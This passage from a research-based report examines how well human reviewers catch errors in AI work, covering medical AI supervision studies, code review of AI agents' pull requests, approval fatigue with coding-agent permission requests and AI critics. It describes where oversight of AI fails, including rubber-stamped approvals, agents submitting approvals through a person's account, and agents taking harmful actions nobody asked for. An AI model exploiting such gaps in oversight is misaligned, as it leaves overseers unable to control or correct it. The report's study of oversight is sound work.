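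Twenty primary care doctors with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then acted as supervisors. They didn't know who had done the interview and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. They could read the transcript and edit the note and the message. Then they either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Another 19 doctors rated the work before and after the supervisors' edits.

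These supervisors had more information than the attending on the phone in section 1, because they could read what the patient had said in the transcript. But they still depended on the interviewer's questions. In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain told the AI that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. She mentioned it only near the end, after the AI asked whether it had missed anything. If the interview had stopped a minute earlier, the transcript would not have included this symptom.

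### The same approval rate for better and worse work

| | AI system | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Overall quality after review rated favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

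An automated rater judged whether the first-choice diagnoses were correct. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same Google model that this version of AMIE used, so its judgments might have been biased toward the AI. But the human raters also thought the AI's diagnoses were more appropriate.

The supervisors approved 56 of the AI's 60 messages and 56 of the 60 from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Yet the first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the AI's cases and in 22 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases. Someone who looked only at the approval rates would think they had done equally good work. (A wrong first choice doesn't always make for a bad message, since the right diagnosis may be among the alternatives and the recommended tests may reveal it.)

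The raters thought the supervisor had made an appropriate decision in only half of the AI's cases. They thought the supervisor hadn't edited the message appropriately in 43%, and that there was too little information to go on in the other 7%. The paper says poor editing occurred in "most cases", which fits its figures only if it means most of the decisions the raters faulted. The raters judged the supervisors' decisions appropriate even less often for the two human groups, in 28% and 40% of cases.

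A 93% approval rate is weak evidence that review is working, because a supervisor who approved everything without reading it would have a rate of 100%.

### Corrections that add errors

The supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Its quality didn't change in the other 43, presumably in some because the supervisors didn't edit it. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20. Edits to the human groups' diagnoses tended to help.

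This could happen even if the supervisors treated everyone's work in the same way. In the notation of section 1 (*e* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the share of correct work wrongly changed), a supervisor who successfully corrects every error he finds increases the number of correct diagnoses only when

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a supervisor corrects 30% of wrong diagnoses and changes 10% of right ones to wrong ones. (These two rates are invented, but the error rates below are roughly those in the study.) In 100 cases from the early-career doctors, 47 diagnoses are wrong. The supervisor corrects 14 of them and makes five right ones wrong, so the number of correct diagnoses rises from 53 to 62. In 100 cases from the AI, only 18 diagnoses are wrong. The supervisor corrects five and makes eight right ones wrong, so the number correct falls from 82 to 79. This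 supervisor increases the number of correct diagnoses only when the subordinate is wrong more than 25% of the time.

The better the subordinate, the more the supervisor's own mistakes matter. If the subordinate were wrong 2% of the time and the supervisor still caught 30% of those errors, the supervisor would do net harm if he changed more than about one right answer in 160 to a wrong one. The search model in section 2 doesn't include this effect because it leaves out false alarms.

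Some of the supervisors' edits helped. The AI's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the human groups' notes. In one case, the AI missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that supervisors could consistently correct such mistakes, probably because they could compare the note with the transcript. The supervisors also improved the AI's follow-up recommendations, one of its weaker points, but worsened its choice of tests, one of its strengths.

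The edits may have been less harmful than the ratings suggest. One reason is regression toward the mean. If a rating is partly luck, a draft with a very high score will probably score lower the next time, even if it is unchanged, and the AI had more of those drafts. The raters may also have valued different things in a note than the supervisors did. Supervisors often shortened the AI's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and a busy colleague might welcome that even if a rater marked it down.

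Supervisors also added recommendations for more urgent care, which all three groups often left out. If one such addition prevents a death, it could matter more than many slightly worse lists of diagnoses, yet it would barely change an average rating of diagnostic quality.

The study also doesn't prove that the AI was better than its supervisors, because the supervisors never interviewed the patients. Other simulations suggest it might have been better. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's plans were at least comparable to those of primary care doctors, and the doctors didn't do better in any area.

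How doctors edit AI drafts may also affect whether the edits help. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others, and revised the rest by telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. Many of the edits adapted a generic answer to local practice, which an outside rater might not recognize as an improvement.

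*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care doctors who reviewed AI recommendations made very few harmful edits. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Vedadi's result. The doctors seem to have used the recommendations to revise their own plans, so an edit was harmful only if it made the doctor's plan worse. Vedadi's supervisors started from the AI's draft, which was often good enough that a change could easily make it worse.

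### An unfamiliar way to practice

The comparison probably makes the human groups look worse than they are, because they couldn't see or examine the patients and had no training in interviewing by text while withholding advice. Primary care doctors normally tell patients what they think as they go. Raters found that the early-career doctors gave individual advice in 28% of their interviews, compared with 10% for the AI and 8% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In Google's own account of the study, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn that the results don't mean the AI is superior to clinicians.

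The task was also unfamiliar to the supervisors, who had no training in it. In interviews, some said they wanted to be able to do more than approve the message or ask for a follow-up, for example by calling the patient themselves. Reviewing an AI case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It also took slightly longer than reviewing a human case, probably because the AI's notes were longer. A supervisor with time for ten full consultations could therefore review about 17 AI cases, far too few to keep up with a chatbot that can interview hundreds of patients at once.

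Hiding the interviewer's identity made the comparison fairer, but it also limits what we can learn from the study about automation bias. In a real clinic, supervisors would know that an AI had written the note and might trust it more or less as a result. Some supervisors in the study may still have guessed which notes were the AI's, because they were much longer than the others.

The ratings are also noisy, since Stutz and Harris say that the results rest on a single rating per case. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and the authors declared that they were Alphabet employees. The AI system is now out of date, because Google has since described a version that holds video consultations and guides patients through physical examinations. If newer versions make fewer errors, supervisors will have fewer to correct and more correct work that they could make worse, but the study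 can't show how often they would do either.

### A doctor watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with a newer version of AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, which they could discuss with their doctor.

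One of seven physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor was to stop the conversation if someone was at risk of harm, if it seriously distressed the patient, if the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. In ACGME's terms, this was close to direct supervision.

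The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected the AI, which had described a past operation as upcoming. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) gives a higher count, with physicians correcting or adding to as many as six chats. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October 2026.

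Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could be as high as 3%. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The patients knew a doctor was watching, so they may have been less likely to test the AI with strange or misleading claims.

The absence of stops also doesn't mean that the AI made no serious mistakes. Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors used the patients' records to establish final diagnoses for the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 55 cases, and its full list included it in 88. No supervisor stopped the conversations with the other ten patients. That isn't necessarily a failure of supervision, because the list was provisional and each patient was about to see a doctor, but it means that the number of stops can't be used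 to measure the number of errors. Nobody had planted errors or had a second supervisor watch the same chats, so the study gives no detection rate.

The clinic's doctors did better against the AI than the clinicians in Vedadi's simulation did. Raters who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patients and read their records, so the result supports the view that text-only simulations underestimate clinicians. But the doctors could also read AMIE's interview before the appointment, so the AI may have contributed to their success.

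In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before seeing the patient. The AI system wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email the transcripts, and some doctors found it inefficient to prepare for the same patient twice.

Watching every conversation takes a physician at least as long as the conversation itself, so it can't be the long-term arrangement if the AI is meant to save doctors' time. Google has moved on to a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing. Neither the Boston study nor the two smaller studies of doctors' edits had the same supervisors oversee both human juniors and the AI, so they can't confirm or refute Vedadi's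 finding that edits improved people's work and made the AI's worse.

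## Human review of AI work in daily use

Records of daily use show what reviewers did, such as how often they approved work, commented on it or skipped the review, and some of the errors found later. They rarely show what share of the errors reviewers caught, because nobody plants errors in ordinary work and firms seldom check it again after someone has approved it. Their advantage is that the reviewers were doing real jobs with real deadlines, mostly without thinking about being studied.

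Software development has the best records of how people review AI work. A developer or an AI coding agent proposes a change to a program in a "pull request". Other people can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the program. GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, logs each step.

### Three times as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice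 as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, and is approximate because the shares and the volume may not have exactly the same starting point.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
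| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI tools reviewed many of the changes that people didn't, and the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If the missing human reviews had been catching many serious errors, that share should have risen. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those errors instead, or quick human approvals had never caught much. But reverts are a crude measure, like deaths in the hospital trials in section 3, because nobody reverts a change over a security hole they haven't noticed. Bug fixes per developer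 also rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

Reviewers at this company were no quicker to approve AI-written code than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-labeled ones were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments, took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, and went through the same number of review rounds. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code.

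Developers' own accounts also suggest that AI has moved work to reviewers. In a survey reported in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI review had already cleared up the small problems. But developers who used AI for reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Those who were struggling may have been quicker to adopt AI review, so this doesn't show that it is useless.

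### Reviews in public repositories

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that AI agents made to public projects on GitHub. But some projects review few changes by anyone. In the projects that also had comparable pull requests by people, 71% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, compared with 65% of the people's.

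Many of these reviews came from other AI tools. If we count only reviews that involved a person, the figures are almost equal, at 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of their comments on human work.

Someone may still have read the code in a pull request that has no recorded review, since a developer can check her own agent's code and merge it without leaving a comment. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in 40% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. They point out that agents' work gets more independent review than human work if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

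Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review of agents' work became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share was falling toward about 14%, the level for human work. People in these projects seem to have trusted agents too much at first, then started to treat their code much like anyone else's.

Individual reviewers, on the other hand, became more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects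 fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards all pull requests.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. The increase was clearly larger than chance for only one agent, GitHub Copilot. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but did not confirm a predicted shift toward comments that take less effort. Even in the latest tenth of reviews, only 42% were approvals, so reviewers were far from approving everything automatically.

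The trends in the two studies are compatible, because people may have reviewed more of the agents' work while the most frequent reviewers became easier to satisfy.

### Code that passes the tests

Companies that can't review everything often rely on automatic tests. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source project) to review 296 AI-written changes from a well-known benchmark. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

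The reviewers would have refused to merge about half of the AI-written changes that passed. That figure allows for their considerable inconsistency. When METR gave them human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, they accepted only 68%. They objected to some of the AI-written code for its style, and to some because they thought it broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

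So careful reviewers catch many problems that tests miss. But the study doesn't show how many bugs the maintainers missed, and they had more reason than usual to be careful, since METR paid them by the hour with a bonus for good reviews. Unlike human developers, the AI systems had no chance to respond to criticism. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

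Rejections in ordinary projects are harder to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites findings that popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and that most of the rejected ones closed without a comment on any line of code. A maintainer may have found a serious bug or just lost interest. Later changes to merged code are ambiguous too. According to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the modifications are corrections.

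### Who gave the approval

All of these figures rest on the assumption that approvals from a person's account came from that person. At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, they often did not. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve every change. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Manji, the company's technical lead, compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his AI agents' sessions.

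Over two weeks in October 2026, 263 changes entered the main program, not counting routine updates by bots, and all had the required approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, and he kept no record of which were his. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from any of these 71 approvals whether a person had made the decision.

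The other approvals came from two engineers, one of whom described using AI agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. Someone reviewing this way can catch the agents' false alarms but can't easily notice what they missed.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. One test had passed in the automatic run but failed in three of five runs on one engineer's own computer. Reviews added little when they only confirmed what the automatic tests had already shown. The attendings in section 4 likewise learned more by going back to the patient.

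### Requests for permission

Coding agents can run commands as well as write code. These commands can delete files or send data elsewhere, so many agents ask the user for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

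An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognizably dangerous.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain this drop, as would the low-prevalence effect from section 2, since each tester saw one bad request among many harmless ones. The detection rate may be higher in real use, because the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it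 had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, just as attending surgeons scrub in for harder operations.

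Approving most requests can be sensible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of a similar system, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer refused seven. If a person needed 20 seconds to read each request properly, reading all 720 would take four hours, or about 34 minutes for each action the reviewer refused. That is a waste of time if a bad command would only overwrite a scratch file, but well worth it if the command would delete a customer database.

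In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve an irreversible one in the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software professionals described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

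Requests may also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the command doesn't show what the script will do. Like the malpractice files in section 3, these reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often users stopped an agent in time.

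Some experienced users change how they supervise instead of ceasing to supervise. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, as an attending does under indirect supervision, though stepping in afterward can't undo an irreversible action. Some interruptions also had other causes, including the 17% that happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

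### Invented references

In law, consulting and science, a named person usually answers for the finished document. Language models sometimes invent references, and some of these have passed several layers of review. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer signed a filing that a colleague had researched with ChatGPT. The filing cited court decisions that didn't exist, and the signing lawyer hadn't looked them up. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

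Similar cases have since appeared in many countries. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of hundreds of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Many involve people who represented themselves, so not every case is a failure by a supervising lawyer. The database also misses invented citations that no judge or opponent noticed, and those that a senior lawyer removed before filing.

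Consultants have had the same problem. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI.

For scientific papers, we can estimate how often such errors get through review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. Some of these may be real references that an author garbled by hand. Peer reviewers had passed all these papers, and presumably so had their authors.

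Even this figure doesn't show the reviewers' detection rate. Suppose reviewers reject every paper in which they find invented references, and nothing else affects acceptance. If 5% of submitted papers had such references and the reviewers found none, 5% of accepted papers would have them. But if half of submitted papers had them and the reviewers found 95% of those, about 5% of accepted papers would still have them. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to check the rejected papers too.

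An invented reference is among the easiest errors to catch, since looking one up usually takes a minute or two and little expertise. The people who signed these documents probably missed the invented ones because they didn't check, and checking a few references at random might have helped. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch because the reviewer has to read it, and these documents may contain more such errors than have been counted.

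### What long use does to the reviewer

Long use of AI may also weaken people's own skills. The strongest measurement of this in experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, some before and some after the centers began using AI to point out possible growths.

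The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before AI arrived and in 22.4% afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this wasn't a randomized trial, and the two groups or the doctors' workload may have differed in ways the study couldn't fully adjust for. Doctors used to AI might also have paid less attention without it while remaining just as capable.

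*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, taken without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is a large part of a reviewer's job. The experiment covered a single short session, so it shows that people learned less with the assistant, not that they lost skills they already had.

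*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on findings of this kind to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who oversees an AI agent needs knowledge of the subject, sustained attention and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. But agents produce more information than people can follow, and they ask for approval so often that people stop thinking about each request. They also take over the work that would otherwise keep people's skills up. Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same problem in 1983, when she wrote that operators get less practice at taking over as a system automates more of their work.

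Some steps in this argument have more support than others. Researchers have measured a drop in doctors' unaided performance, weaker learning among programmers, and a falling refusal rate in long sessions of permission requests. The conclusion that these effects add up to a lasting loss of the ability to oversee AI is an inference. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the programming experiment asked anyone to review an AI system's work, and the testers who missed dangerous commands might have done better after a night's sleep. A direct test would give the same reviewers work with planted errors at the start and after a year of supervising agents, and compare their results with those of people who had kept doing the work themselves.

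Reviewing may also preserve some skills. A developer who corrects an agent's design every day is practicing design, even if she writes little code. But Carrasco's experiment with accounting students, in section 5, suggests that reviewing alone may do less to preserve the ability to spot mechanical errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions to them. If tired reviewers approve bad actions and developers use those approvals in training, the next system may learn that the actions are acceptable. Wen's experiment in section 6 showed a version of this loop with hired evaluators. It would occur with permission requests only if developers treated a click on "approve" as evidence that the action was good.

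## Tests of ways to help reviewers catch more errors

Hospitals, airports and AI companies have tried various ways to raise reviewers' detection rates. The oldest is to add a second reviewer, and the largest studies of this method come from breast cancer screening.

### Two readers and an arbiter

In England's screening program, two readers examine every mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group makes the decision, a step called arbitration.

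*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers a year of results for 805,206 women. The first readers recalled 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers recalled 6.19%. After arbitration, the recall rate was 4.08%. The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the program found.

So the program found more cancers than the first readers would have found alone, and it recalled fewer women. Without arbitration, finding more cancers usually means raising more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 Dutch screens, counting every woman whom either radiologist recalled. The second radiologist added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms.

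The English program needed about 1,280 second readings to find each additional cancer. These cancers were smaller than the others and tended to be less aggressive, so some might never have harmed the woman. The first readers also knew that a second reader would follow, so they may have been less careful than a lone reader.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the second reader should see the first reader's decision. It used records of 1.1 million women. For about a third of them, the second reader couldn't see the decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. So hiding the decision seems to have helped second readers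 question the first reader's false alarms, but not find the cancers the first reader missed.

Centers that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. But the first readers at those centers also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier decision to see, so the centers probably differed in other ways.

The data came from a trial of another remedy, in which the two readers took each batch of mammograms in different orders so that they wouldn't both be tired when they read the same ones. According to NIHR Evidence, a British summary service, the readers showed little fatigue. As they worked through a batch of about 40, they called back fewer women for further tests without finding fewer cancers.

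### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested this with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient. According to ECRI, an American patient safety organization, 33% of the pairs who had to double-check caught a dosing error, compared with 9% of the others. All of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the others.

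In a simulation published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with a colleague who checked independently.

| Share of errors found | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The drop among the less experienced nurses could be chance, but they clearly didn't gain much. Two nurses together missed 22% of errors, about what the formula for high dependence in section 2 predicts. If each had missed 33.7% independently, together they would have missed about 11%. One reason for the difference is that people relax when they know someone will check after them. The less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The double check also took about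 five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

In daily work, the second check is rarely independent. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required an independent double check. The nurses double-checked more than 90% of these, but only 36 doses independently. Usually, one nurse told the other what to expect. Among the doses that required a double check, those that got one had 72 errors per 100, and those where nurses skipped it or left it incomplete had 71. The hospital's double checks took an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day.

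When the check was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors than the rest (29 per 100 compared with 37). Nurses may be good at sensing when they need help, or the ones who ask for a check may be more careful anyway. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors or harm.

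Adding a specific instruction can take much less effort. In another simulation that ECRI summarizes, second nurses working from a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when it had no instruction to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it included one. GPT-4's lists of points to check, in section 6, had no such effect, but the nurses' instruction was for a quick check that is always relevant. An instruction like this works only for errors that someone has anticipated.

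### Reviewing audits in person

Audit managers used to review workpapers mainly at the client's office, where they could question the preparer. Email and electronic files let them review from elsewhere. In *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel paired auditors who prepared workpapers with auditors who reviewed them, either face to face or electronically.

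Preparers whose work was due for electronic review documented it less well than those due for face-to-face review. The electronic reviewers didn't notice or allow for this, and they made worse judgements than the face-to-face reviewers. So part of the benefit of meeting in person came before the review began, perhaps because preparers expected to have to explain themselves.

Reading on a screen may be a separate problem. In *The effect of electronic audit environments on performance*, 48 experienced auditors looked for planted errors, and those who worked electronically found fewer than those who worked on paper. Both studies date from the 2000s, when electronic files were newer to auditors, so screens may hinder them less now. The benefit of being able to question the preparer is less likely to have faded, but neither study measured it separately.

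### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns right away whether she caught it. The added images also make targets more common and let her employer estimate her detection rate.

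Laboratory evidence suggests that the method could work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more targets afterward, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Some of the gain may come from people becoming more willing to report a target, which also raises false alarms. It is hard to show that the method helps screeners catch more real weapons, because real weapons are so rare.

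Planted errors could also provide the detection rates that are missing from most of the records in section 8. A company could add known errors to AI drafts, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone uses the work. But measuring an individual reviewer's rate would take time. A reviewer who gets one planted error each workday would take about five months to get 100. If she caught 60 of them, the company would know only that her true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The estimate would also apply only to the types of error the company had planted.

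### AI critics

The second reviewer can also be an AI system. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described them, which provided examples for training and testing CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. It also raised more false alarms, both invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its comments wrote reviews about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they found few bugs that it had missed.

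OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second review by a contractor produced a much lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critic, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly low. Part of this gap arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Persuasive critiques could also have led some contractors to underrate good answers.

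CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code written by a 2024 chatbot. AI review has since become routine at the software company described in section 8, but AI reviewers still missed errors in more recent tests.

### One hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important. He had several AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The same model found nothing new when asked again, so the gain came from using different systems.

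The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results, but no system flagged the omission. People showed the same weakness with incomplete accounts in section 4, since a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

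Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which roughly seven matched a planted error. Some of the other comments may also have been right, because the papers probably had errors besides the planted ones. Still, a person would have to sort through all the comments, which would cost far more than the 30 cents per paper spent on running the model.

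The 71% also isn't an estimate of how many real errors these systems would find. Litvak made the errors harder to find because the models had caught nearly all of his first set. An AI system decided which comments matched which errors, and he only spot-checked its decisions. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

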